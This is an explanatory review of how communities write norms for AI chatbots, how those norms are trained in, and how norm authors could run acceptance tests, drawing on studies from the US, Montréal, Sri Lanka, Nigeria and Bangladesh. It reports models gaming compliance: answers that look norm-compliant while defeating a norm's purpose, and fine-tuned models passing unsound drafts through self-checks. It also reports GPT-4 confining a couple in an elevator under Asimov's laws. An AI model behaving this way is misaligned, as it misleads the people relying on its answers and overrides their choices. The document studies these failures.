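# Community-led evaluation and acceptance testing of AI models tuned to a community's norms

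## What does it mean for a community to accept or reject a model built on its norms?

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue and respond to text by training on huge amounts of it. How the chatbot treats people depends largely on the further training its developer gives it. Some developers now list the principles they want it to follow, often in a document called a "constitution", and a community can write such a list too. A norm-tuned model is one that someone has shaped, by training or standing instructions, to follow a written set of norms. The people who proposed, debated or voted on those norms are its norm authors. Once the model has been tuned, the community still has to decide whether to use it. The community accepts the model if it starts using it on the basis of its outputs, the answers it gives, and rejects the model if it refuses it or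 sends it back.

Community norms tend to be short sentences about conduct. *Community Models*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, describes several. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that explains technical concepts through local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted local, community-driven solutions ahead of outside interventions. A group of people returning from long prison terms wanted the model always to put legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks an outside expert panel would probably have missed this need.

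Suppose a tenants' association of 300 members has written 12 norms for a chatbot that will advise tenants on repairs, rent and eviction, and must now decide whether to put it into use. Norm 7 is "Tell tenants where to get free legal advice before they sign anything." The members who proposed it had watched neighbours sign away their homes on the doorstep, for cash and under a deadline. A tenant writes that the landlord is offering $1,500 to leave by the end of the month and wants a signature tonight, and asks how to fill in the form. The chatbot first gives the address of a free legal clinic that is open on Tuesdays. It then goes through the form line by line and recommends signing tonight to avoid losing the money. This response follows the wording of norm 7, but it encourages the kind of signature the norm was meant to prevent.

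### Three ways of putting norms into a model

The AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Developers start with a model that helpfully follows instructions, even bad ones, and give it potentially harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer against one randomly drawn principle, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, each with a newly drawn principle, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, the new model produces pairs of answers, a judging model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and those picks provide the reward for further training.

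The instructions for this can be very plain. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) prints prompts that give the critic a principle and an answer and require it to return its reasons and a short list of required changes. The reviser then works only from that critique, without seeing the principle.

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that each example in preference tuning contains a user's question and two responses, one of which annotators preferred. Training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. The tenants could make these choices themselves without writing any norms. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves the values unstated inside the data, along with the biases of whoever made the comparisons, whereas people can read, cite and dispute a written document. The two methods can also be combined, as when Kyrychenko's team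 trained on pairs in which written principles guided the choice.

A third way, which requires no training, is to check each draft against the norms when the model answers. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the norms with the question, writes a draft, scores it from 1 to 5 on every norm, and rewrites it if any score falls below 3. *Reflect* compares this method with giving the same models the norms only as standing instructions. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's outputs, counted how often responses broke one of twelve deliberately unusual principles. Checking cut the rate from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent for GPT-4.1-Mini and from 47.3 to 13.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

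Later in the same year, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained models to check their responses against whatever norms they were given, so that a community could add new norms without retraining. On principles absent from training, an AI judge preferred these models to models given only standing instructions in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons, and to a constitutionally trained model in about 77 per cent. The second figure comes from one small model. The constitutionally trained model had also not been trained on the principles tested, so the figure does not show which method would work better for a community that could afford to train a model on its own norms.

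### Where the meaning gets lost

Whichever method a developer chooses, the members' intention has to pass through several hands before it becomes an answer on a tenant's phone.

Some of what members mean can first be lost when they write the norm. CIP found that people often come up with abstract values before concrete needs. It is easy to agree on "be respectful" and much harder to spell it out as conduct. Norm 7 is more concrete, but it still doesn't mention the doorstep, the cash or the deadline. Legislatures leave drafts and debates that help later readers work out what a law was for. Constitutional training keeps no comparable record, as He and colleagues point out.

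Writing the norms in more detail would have two drawbacks, length and rigidity. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a document of over 300 lines that was needed to define a single category, harassment, precisely enough for consistent labelling. Twelve norms at that length would take up some 3,600 lines, which few of the 300 tenants would read, let alone debate. On rigidity, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models that clear rules can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly".

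More meaning can be lost when developers turn the norm into a training signal. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on statements from members of the US public, which they had to reword. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turns a requirement into a comparison, so a rude answer can be chosen if the alternative is ruder. The team also dropped statements that no change to the constitution could achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Norm 7 would become something like "Choose the response that most clearly tells the tenant where to get free legal advice before signing". The answer with the clinic's address in its first line would score very well on that principle.

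A judge then has to apply the principle, and judges interpret principles differently. "Minimise harm" may cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. In a study by He and colleagues, five judge models assessed whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For two of them, one on universal equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of scenarios. Telling the judges how to read a rule, such as narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose, generally made their judgements more consistent, but consistent judges can still share a reading of norm 7 that no tenant had in mind.

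Norms also conflict, and the training signal may not indicate which should take priority. Huang and colleagues added each principle to the constitution independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

Finally, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested whether a model trained on Anthropic's 58 published principles followed them better than the same model without that training. For each principle, an AI judge chose the response that fitted it better. Across all principles, the judge chose the trained model's response 45.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The trained model did best on cautions, such as care with medical advice (62 per cent), and badly on positive or abstract aims, such as being friendly (26 per cent). The judge was a small model and all the training conversations concerned harmlessness, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they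 make it hard to assume that a model trained on a principle will follow it better than before.

Large commercial models showed the gap too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published rules, using scenarios that force two values into conflict. In a random sample of these scenarios, AI judges flagged at least one model as non-compliant or ambiguous in 23.9 per cent of cases, and all five in 1.1 per cent. Where the models disagreed most with one another, the judges flagged all five in 5.1 per cent of cases. When every model fails, the rules are probably at fault, and the researchers did find contradictory principles in them. Newer models may well score better, but training cannot make a model follow two contradictory rules at once.

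Models that Bell and colleagues had fine-tuned on the corrected answers from *Reflect* could do worse in the draft-checking procedure than ordinary models. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned to make answers look compliant, even mentioning principles by name, and that this let unsound drafts pass the self-check. If so, the clinic's address above the signing instructions would be an example of the same fault.

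### Why approving the text is not enough

A vote on the 12 norms tests the first link in this chain, from intention to wording, but only imperfectly, because each member reads a norm with its intention already in mind. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside. Most people would approve of the law when they read it and object only when they saw how the model applied it.

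When tenants judge an answer, they judge the combined result of the drafting, the rewording, the judge's reading and the training. Draft-checking may involve no training, but the model still has to interpret the norms, so the same reasoning applies. If an answer is bad, someone has to compare the norm, the training principle and the output to find out which step failed. A good answer is evidence mainly about that question and others like it. Members may also find that they like an answer that breaks a norm, in which case the norm needs revising. Beltoft and colleagues allow for this in their proposal, under which a community would keep drafting, testing and refining its constitution.

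### Acceptance testing, and what moral criteria change

Buyers of custom software have long faced a similar problem. A developer delivers a system described in a contract, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. *An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing* (Wallace, 1986), a guide for the US National Bureau of Standards, follows a 1983 federal guideline in defining acceptance testing as formal testing that establishes whether a system meets its acceptance criteria and so enables the customer to decide whether to accept it. The practice is older than the guideline, since Wallace cites a book chapter on it from 1973.

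In software acceptance testing, the customer and developer agree on the criteria when they define the requirements. Each test case states an input and the expected output. A policy, also agreed beforehand, sets how many unresolved faults of each type the customer will tolerate, and a named person has the authority to sign off. Wallace insists on measurable criteria, such as one second to clear the screen rather than "fast response time". She also warns that a developer may design tests around features already known to work, and advises customers to add stressful and unusual cases. Wallace and Cherniavsky (1990), in *Guide to Software Acceptance*, add that the decision can be rejection, partial acceptance or total acceptance, and that the buyer remains accountable for it even after delegating the work.

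Much of this applies to the tenants too, but the demand for measurable criteria is harder to meet. Respect can't be measured directly, and nobody can write down the one correct reply to a frightened tenant and compare the chatbot's words with it. People have to judge the replies, and their judgments differ. When Bell and colleagues hired 162 annotators to say which of two responses better followed a set of principles, an individual annotator agreed with the majority of the others in only 52 to 73 per cent of comparisons, depending on the subject. Some of the disagreement is presumably due to carelessness, but the researchers accept that some reflects reasonable differences over what a principle means, which better instructions would not remove. A software buyer also usually settles on one position in the end, but an association of 300 may not.

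The tenants can still agree in advance on how to count violations, even without an exact definition of "respectful". They can decide that a panel of members will judge a set number of outputs, that an output the panel judges to break a norm is a violation, and that the chatbot fails if it exceeds a certain number of violations. That limit applies to the panel's judgments rather than to the norm itself. An acceptance test, in this setting, is a test with a pass rule fixed in advance that decides whether the people a system was built for will accept it. Setting the rule before anyone has seen the results matters more here than in ordinary software, because a loosely worded norm lets people reinterpret a disappointing score.

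People can judge a model's outputs without testing whether to accept it, as they do in rating and auditing. Rating gives outputs a score or a ranking. For *Reflect*, fifty participants scored from 1 to 5 how well responses fitted the principles, so that the researchers could check their AI judge. The scores had no consequences for the participants, who had not written the principles and were not deciding whether to accept a chatbot. In a participatory audit, people affected by a system search for its failures. A tenant who spends an afternoon coaxing the chatbot into recommending doorstep signatures, and succeeds once, has done a good audit but learned almost nothing about how often the failure happens. Wallace made much the same distinction for software, between testing that aims to discover errors and testing that aims to show the customer an acceptable system.

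Accepting or rejecting a model means deciding whether to use it. The tenants' association could have an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 and an audit listing nine failures and still not know whether to switch the chatbot on, because neither result comes with a rule for turning it into a yes or no. The decision can also be partial. If the violations mostly involve norm 7, the tenants might accept the chatbot for questions about repairs but refuse it, for now, for anything a landlord wants signed.

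## Have norm authors ever judged the model built from their norms?

If the tenants test their chatbot, they will find few precedents to copy. Researchers have built several models from principles, criteria or examples that community members supplied, but the people who judged the results were mostly not those members. The clearest exception comes from Montréal, where residents who had helped to set the criteria compared a tuned image model with the original. They did so for research, and no launch depended on the result.

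How much the tenants can learn from a trial depends on who wrote the norms, how the norms were built into the model, who judged the outputs, and whether the judges could have stopped anything.

### A constitution from the US public

*Collective Constitutional AI*, by Huang and colleagues, is the largest of these trials by number of norm authors. In 2023 the team, from CIP and Anthropic, used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults who matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The team admitted only people who had at least read or talked about generative AI, because pilots without that filter had produced poor data.

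The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers told them in the instructions that the result would be rules for training a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. From these they took the ones with the highest group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree, and stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution for its Claude models. The two documents shared roughly half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good conduct than forbade bad conduct.

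The team then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which it called the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the number of training steps and the random seed. This is a strong design because any systematic difference between the norm-tuned model and its baseline must come from the constitutions. One weakness is that both models trained on the same collection of harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues later thought that prompts chosen to suit the public's principles might have worked better. A model can't learn much from a principle about disability access if its training prompts rarely involve disability.

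None of the 1,002 norm authors judged the result. The judges were paid US raters from Surge AI, a different company from the one that had recruited the authors. Each rater talked with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred at every turn. They judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmlessness in others, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. Each pair of models was compared 500 times. The third model in these pairings was Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial Anthropic model included as a reference point.

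The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, a chess scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. With Claude Instant fixed at 0, the public model scored 6.0 ± 9.1 for helpfulness and the standard model 8.0 ± 9.2, a gap much smaller than the error on either score. On harm, the public model scored 0.0 ± 8.9 and the standard model 22.0 ± 8.9. A 22-point gap corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100 under the usual formula for the expected win rate, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in points.

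It is less clear whether the standard model scored higher on harmfulness or harmlessness. The results table labels the row "harmfulness", which would make 22 the worse score, but the text calls the same numbers "harmlessness", which would make 22 the better score. The text is probably right, since it describes the numbers as win rates. Either way, Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant and conclude that people found little difference between the models on either measure.

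The bigger problem for the tenants is that the raters were asked which reply was more helpful. That is a reasonable question about a chatbot, but it isn't about the public's constitution. A rater who doesn't know norm 7 might well prefer the chatbot that fills in the landlord's form fastest.

The bias results relate more closely to the norms. The researchers used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people that leave out the information needed to answer them, to measure how often a model fills the gap with a stereotype. The public model showed less bias than the standard model on all nine social dimensions tested, and less than Claude Instant on six. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. These results are the study's best quantitative evidence that what people asked for changed what the model did, but they are indirect. No participant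 chose the benchmark, and because bias fell on every dimension, it is hard to attribute the change to any particular principle.

Another automated test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model's answers matched every group slightly less well than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though a representative sample of Americans had supplied its norms. Huang and colleagues think the public model more often declined to give an opinion, because its constitution asked for impartiality. If so, its answers were less like the public's because it was following the public's norms. Measuring how closely a model resembles a community is therefore a poor substitute for asking the community's members whether the model did what they wanted.

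Two of the researchers also read both constitutions, wrote prompts designed to bring out the differences, and compared the models' answers. When asked "Was the moon landing faked?", the public model explained at length why the scientific consensus holds the landing to be real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model tended to agree with principles that appeared only in the public constitution, and the standard model tended not to. These examples suggest that the training had some of the intended effect, but the researchers chose the prompts to find a contrast, and a model can much more easily agree with a principle than follow it.

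Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how closely a model adheres to its constitution, and they recommend building one. They also regret not showing participants examples of model behaviour before the vote. The norm authors saw no outputs while they were writing and judged none afterwards. Calling them back might have been difficult, because the team had deliberately collected only random identifiers, not names. A community that wants its norm authors to judge the finished model should ask them, before the first vote, for permission to contact them again. Even if the 1,002 participants had returned and disliked the model, they would have had no way to refuse it under the process.

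### Montréal residents and an image model

In the Montréal trial, reported in *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from written descriptions, so that its images of parks, squares and streets would come closer to what residents want from public space. City planners can use such images to try out designs or illustrate consultations.

The researchers contacted 100 community organisations, and 30 of them collaborated over two years, including a Congolese community centre, a women's centre and an LGBTQ+ centre. In six workshops, 28 participants compared pairs of pictures of existing public places and described their reactions. This produced 634 concepts, ranging from lighting to multilingual signs. Merging similar concepts reduced the list to 35, and 34 interviews and another workshop with 18 participants reduced it to six criteria: accessibility,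 safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

Those six words served as criteria for comparing images and did not go into the model as text. Eighteen annotators compared pairs of generated images on a web page, moving a slider towards the image that did better on a criterion or leaving it in the middle. The page showed three of the six criteria at a time, because people who tried all six in a pilot found it tiring. After cleaning the data, the researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to tune the model by direct preference optimisation.

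The method needs a single winner for each pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the three criteria and left neutral answers out. A plaza that looked more comfortable and more inviting but less accessible therefore counted in training as the better plaza. This discards the judgment that matters most to someone in a wheelchair. The researchers also tuned versions on one criterion each, but this did not reliably help. When the prompt described a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms, the version tuned for accessibility drew more stairs.

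After the tuning, residents judged the outputs. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, puts the number at 25, meeting in a workshop held after the training data had been collected. They compared images from the tuned model with images from the baseline model, the untouched Stable Diffusion XL. Across 2,100 comparisons they preferred the tuned model 700 times and the baseline 300 times, and gave a neutral judgment 1,100 times. (The first paper gives the total as 2,200, but its own three counts add up to 2,100, which is the figure in Mushkani's later work.)

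These counts give two correct success rates, which support different claims. The tuned model won 700 of all 2,100 comparisons, or 33.3 per cent, give or take about two points. It won 70 per cent (700 of 1,000) of the comparisons in which residents chose a side.

The 70 per cent figure suggests that tuning moved the images towards what residents prefer, because their choices should have split roughly evenly if it had changed nothing they cared about. The researchers also inspected the images and found that the tuned ones often had clearer walkways and better seating. But the 33 per cent figure means that a resident shown a pair of images has only about one chance in three of preferring the tuned one, which is a weak basis for telling a city council that the model now reflects residents' values.

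It would be just as accurate to add the neutral judgments to the tuned model's wins and say that it did no worse than the baseline in 86 per cent of comparisons. Someone could use the same results to promote the model or discredit it, depending on which figure they chose. If this had been an acceptance test, the residents would have needed to agree beforehand on how to count neutral judgments.

These percentages don't measure whether the images were good enough. An image can win a comparison even when both images lack a ramp, and the researchers found that ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared inconsistently after tuning. The neutral judgments don't measure this either. The instructions for the earlier labelling allowed annotators to use the middle of the slider when both images suited the criterion equally or when neither did. If the workshop residents used it the same way,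 the 1,100 neutral judgments combine pairs in which both images were fine with pairs in which both were useless, and the totals don't separate them.

In the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) considers why so many judgments were neutral. Some pairs of images looked too much alike. Vague prompts made this worse, and images from residents' own prompts drew fewer neutral answers than images from prompts written by a language model. Some pairs may have offered an even trade-off, with one image better on comfort and the other on safety. Neutral answers were especially common for inclusivity and diversity, and they stayed common even when the two images were of good quality and clearly different. Mushkani takes this as a sign that the values themselves are contested. That may be so, but participants also said that inclusivity was hard to see in a picture. Even clearly different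 images may not show whether a newcomer would feel welcome in either place.

#### Were these the same residents?

Whether the Montréal workshop counts as norm authors judging their own model depends on how many of the 25 participants had taken part in the earlier stages. Neither the 2025 paper nor Mushkani's two later works give that number. Mushkani and colleagues broke the choices down by person and found that most participants leaned modestly towards the tuned model, while two showed no clear preference. They explain that these two had joined late and missed the sessions that established the six criteria. This explanation suggests that the others had attended at least some of those sessions, so most of the judges were probably norm authors in the sense used here.

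Only 18 people annotated the images used as training data, so at least seven of the 25 workshop participants had not contributed to it.

The researchers suggest that people who had worked on the criteria were better able than the two latecomers to recognise the improvement. Another explanation is that people who had put two years into the project wanted it to have worked. A third is that the annotators among them were looking at images tuned to their own taste. Two latecomers are too few to choose between these explanations or to rule out chance. Still, the tenants should keep in mind that the members who fought for norm 7 will know best what it was for but may also be the most eager to see it succeed.

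Neither the workshop nor the 25 residents had any power over the model. Mushkani's later work proposes that cities give residents' groups a role in pausing or rolling back such systems.

### Three communities that finished a constitution and then drifted away

The US trial depended on a closed commercial model. CIP wanted other groups to be able to repeat the process with open models, so it built the Community Models tools, which the Sri Lankan journalists, the Nigerian influencers and the people returning from prison used to write their norms. Members of each group proposed principles, voted on one another's proposals through Polis, and kept those that had high support in every opinion group. The system then checked each draft answer against the resulting constitution and revised it before showing it to the user, without any further training of the model.

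The constitutions set quite demanding requirements. The journalists wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain how AI policy would affect different parts of Sri Lankan society. The influencers wanted warnings when a plan came close to an ethical line on privacy, misinformation or cultural respect. The former prisoners' group, the Second Life Project, wanted a safe place for members to ask questions they couldn't ask elsewhere, because a therapist employed by a parole department can pass on what a client says.

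All three groups completed their constitutions and got working models. CIP writes that the same people "often" did not use the models much afterward, but it gives no usage figures.

This was the most realistic test in one respect, because the people who had written the norms had access to the model and were free not to use it. Judged by use alone, these communities largely did not accept their models. But drifting away from a model is different from rejecting it because of its answers, and the difference affects what a developer should do next. The developer should look for a different task or a better way of reaching people if they say the model isn't useful, but go back to the training or the wording if they say it breaks their norms.

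CIP thinks people didn't use the chatbots because they didn't find them useful enough. Most people use AI alone, for whatever is on their mind, and a member who wants a certain style of answer can ask ChatGPT for it. CIP cites a classic finding from research on technology adoption that perceived usefulness is the best predictor of whether people take up a tool. It also admits that it had no good plan for getting the chatbots into people's daily routines. CIP based this explanation partly on conversations with the communities, and after spending a year building the tools, it had little reason to advertise that people weren't using them.

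This has some support, because three groups with very different constitutions behaved in much the same way, which would be odd if each had found its model violating its norms. However, all three models ran on the same software, so a fault in the drafting and checking steps could have affected all of them. Bell and colleagues found that a similar procedure reduced violations without eliminating them, so we can't assume that the answers were faithful.

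The two explanations also overlap in places. The journalists asked for fluent Tamil, among other things, so a model with clumsy Tamil would have been both unfaithful and useless. The Second Life Project has another possible explanation, which has little to do with either: someone who has learned not to confide in a therapist may also hesitate to confide in a chatbot, however well it follows the rules.

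On balance, the non-use is better evidence about the models' usefulness than about their fidelity to their constitutions, which nobody reports having checked. CIP could have tested both by showing each group twenty answers from its model beside twenty from an ordinary chatbot. Members could have said which set followed the constitution and, separately, which chatbot they would rather use. If they had chosen their own model only on the first question, it would have been faithful to the constitution but not what they wanted. CIP now recommends side-by-side demonstrations for future projects, and starting from specific situations where existing chatbots fail the community.

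CIP's main conclusion is that communities should concentrate on systems that serve a whole institution, such as AI tutors in a school district, triage in a hospital or case management in a court. This seems right, but users of these systems would lose the one power that CIP's three communities had, which was to stop using the model. A journalist can switch to another chatbot, but a pupil whose school has adopted an AI tutor can't, so low use will no longer reveal that something is wrong. If the tenants' association replaces its telephone advice line with the chatbot, its members won't be able to switch either.

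### Contributors and evaluators in two smaller studies

Two further studies involved community members at both ends, as contributors and as evaluators, but mostly used different people for the two jobs.

For their study of gender bias, *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*, Dal Molin and Rowe built a dataset with 65 participants and used it to fine-tune LLaMA 3.1 8B, a fairly small open language model. Another 19 participants then tested the tuned model for gender bias by interacting with it. Dal Molin and Rowe present the study as a proof of concept for treating fine-tuning as a kind of repair, if it rests on care, consent and the participants' agency.

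The advantage of separating the two groups is that the 19 evaluators had no stake in the dataset, so they could not be pleased just to recognise their own work, as some of the Montréal judges might have been. But they could not judge, at least from their own experience, whether the model had learned what the 65 contributors meant. If a contributor supplied an example because of a particular slight at work, an evaluator could find the model's answer unbiased without knowing that it had missed the point.

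The second study, *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026), allowed for a little overlap. It focused on speech that belittles a minority without being openly hateful, which moderators from the majority tend to allow. The researchers worked with Hindus and Chakmas, the largest religious and Indigenous ethnic minorities in Bangladesh. Over a month in late 2024, 11 members of each community collected a total of 132 examples in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups and explained why each one hurt. Some explanations drew on scripture or documents about Indigenous rights, others on experience.

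Here the norms were a collection of annotated cases, which the system used through retrieval-augmented generation, without any training. When a user submits a text, the software searches the collection for similar passages and gives them to GPT-4, which then writes feedback on whether the text might offend. The community can add or correct an example without changing the model, and a critic can trace feedback to the passage it was based on.

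Two groups judged the output. The first was two experts, one from each minority, who had not contributed to the collection. They checked the factual accuracy of feedback generated with and without the community's examples for ten randomly chosen posts. One post told people who wanted the army out of the hills that they didn't even know how little they knew. GPT-4 alone identified nothing hurtful in it. With the community's examples, the system flagged it as potentially dismissive or condescending, and the Chakma expert found this feedback more accurate.

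The same expert also found a failure in the system's feedback on a post that combined an outdated and offensive term for Indigenous people with a sexual obscenity aimed at Indigenous women. With or without the community's examples, the system commented on the term but not the obscenity. The feedback would have seemed sensible to a reader who didn't know the slang, which is a good reason to have members look at outputs. Still, ten posts and one expert per community give little evidence of how often such failures occur.

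The other judges were 15 people from majority and minority groups, three of whom had taken part in an earlier phase. There were only two experts, so at least one of the three must have helped write the collection. The judges saw feedback in five styles, modelled on a teacher, a mediator, a judge, a representative and a protector, and picked the one they found most useful. Their choices were related to ethnicity (majority or Indigenous minority, p = 0.010) but not clearly to religion (p = 0.60). With 15 people, both results are fragile. More importantly, the participants were choosing a tone of voice. Nobody asked the 22 contributors as a group whether the system had correctly identified why their examples hurt, and none of the evaluators' choices could have kept it from going into use.

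Some newer work leaves community members out of the judging. *CommunityBench* (2026) measures how well models infer the norms of online communities, drawing mainly on Reddit, and uses AI judges to score the answers. This allows testing of many models against many communities, but a high score would not show whether a Reddit community's own members would accept the model.

### The trials side by side

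Only the US participants and CIP's three communities wrote anything like a constitution, so "norms" in this table also covers criteria, comparisons and annotated examples.

| Trial | Who supplied the norms | How the norms entered the model | Who judged the outputs | Could a verdict stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, United States | 1,002 adults who proposed and voted on statements | Training on principles reworded from 95 ideas | Paid raters from another company, plus automated tests | No |
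| Mushkani and colleagues, Montréal | Residents working with 30 community organisations | Training on 35,510 image comparisons by 18 annotators | 25 residents, most of whom had probably helped to set the criteria | No |
| CIP, three communities | Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers, people returning from prison | Checking each draft answer against the constitution | No formal judges; members tried the models | No formal verdict, but members could stop using the model |
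| Dal Molin and Rowe, gender bias | 65 contributors to a dataset | Fine-tuning on the dataset | 19 other participants | Proof of concept only |
| Das and colleagues, Bangladesh | 22 Hindu and Chakma contributors | Retrieval of their examples when the model answers | Two community experts and 15 evaluators, three of whom had taken part earlier | No |

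## Should members judge the outputs themselves, or leave it to experts or AI judges?

On the evidence so far, members should judge the outputs themselves for most norms. The tenants could instead hire outside raters for their chatbot, as *Collective Constitutional AI* did, or send its answers to a housing lawyer or to a second language model that could judge thousands overnight. Any of these would save members a lot of evenings. Experts can answer the factual questions that members would otherwise have to guess at, and an AI judge can take over some of the work once someone has checked it against members' own verdicts.

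### What members notice

The members who proposed norm 7 remember the doorstep signings that prompted it. They would object at once to an answer that gives the clinic's address and then recommends signing tonight. An outsider who has only the text might see the address and mark the norm as met.

Researchers have compared insiders with outsiders mostly on images and offensive language. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, who looked at real photographs and AI-generated images of six common objects, including cars, cooking pots and storefronts. Annotators recognised ordinary photographs from their own region as typical of it more often than outsiders did. Outsiders were more willing to accept stereotypes, such as rural scenes with rudimentary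 buildings for Africa or plates of meat and potatoes for Europe. One annotator in Europe said they looked for undeveloped houses to decide whether a background was African. A developer who tuned an image model to please these outsiders could teach it the stereotype.

Outsiders can also be too strict. *ModelCitizens* (2025) separates "missed harm", where outsiders overlook content that hurts the group it targets, from "amplified harm", where they object to content the group finds harmless. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Telling outside raters to be stricter would therefore fix some of their errors and worsen others.

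Belonging to the same community doesn't guarantee agreement, though. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs that some members of those communities have reclaimed. Agreement within the three groups was very low, at 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The posts often didn't make clear who was speaking or why, and in interviews the annotators said their own histories shaped how they interpreted the posts.

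These annotators shared no written norms. The tenants have twelve, which they have debated, and that should bring their judgments closer together. But an association that picked one tenant to speak for the rest would be treating membership as enough to make someone's judgment the standard, a mistake Chance and colleagues warn about.

Hall and colleagues recommend using both insiders and outsiders, because comparing the two exposes stereotypes. The tenants could do this with little effort by asking a few outsiders to judge some of the same answers. If outsiders pass an answer that members fail, the norm's wording probably leaves out something members know, which they may want to add.

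### The case for leaving behaviour to experts

A serious argument against having members judge outputs at all is that they may not know which outputs serve their goals. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, a member of the public rating a chatbot's responses to someone in a health crisis. Alice wants the person to survive, so she prefers the responses she thinks will improve the odds. But she has no medical training, and if she guesses wrong, her ratings will favour responses that work against what she wants.

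Konya and colleagues call this normative-empirical conflation: a judgment about what should happen gets mixed up with a prediction about what will. They write a person's approval of an answer as

φ(h,a) = Σ φ(h,f) × Δp_h(f|a)

where the sum runs over possible futures f. The term φ(h,f) is how well the future f fits what person h wants, and Δp_h(f|a) is how much h thinks answer a changes the probability of that future. Only Alice can supply her wants, but a doctor can supply better predictions. If a developer adds up the ratings of a thousand people like Alice, the total contains a thousand amateur medical forecasts.

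Conflating facts with values can also make people seem to disagree about values when they don't. Suppose two tenants read an answer that advises refusing the landlord's $1,500. Both want the family to keep its home. One fails the answer because she expects the landlord to evict the family anyway, leaving it without the money. The other passes it because he thinks the landlord has no case. A housing lawyer could quickly tell them whether the landlord has one.

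Under the proposed remedy, the public sets objectives and experts work out which behaviour achieves them. The formula then uses the group's support for each objective instead of what each person wants, and the best available prediction of whether an answer will achieve that objective instead of each person's guess.

Konya and colleagues tried this on chatbot conversations about mental health, which they divided into general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk cases. About 300 members of the US public discussed what a chatbot should bring about or avoid, and submitted more than 1,000 statements. GPT-4 turned those with broad support into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts reworded them. About 300 other members of the public then voted on the objectives. The researchers kept those that more than 75 per cent supported overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic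 segment. The final lists contained good outcomes, bad outcomes and values such as compassion. Between 96 and 98 per cent of voters supported the lists, including at least 92 per cent in every segment.

The experts then produced 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation, with GPT-4's help. The rules describe conduct that someone can check, such as never telling users that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms. Experts assessed whether following each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. Finally, GPT-4o graded how well each response followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and a formula combined the grades:

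score = Σ (grade on rule × weight of rule) ÷ Σ (weight of rule)

A response that follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

To test the score, mental health experts rated how well 65 responses fitted the objectives. The score correlated strongly with their ratings (r = 0.841), though the weights added almost nothing, since a simple average of the grades correlated nearly as well (r = 0.833). The score's AUC was 0.964, which means that it ranks a response the experts rated positively above one they rated negatively about 96 per cent of the time.

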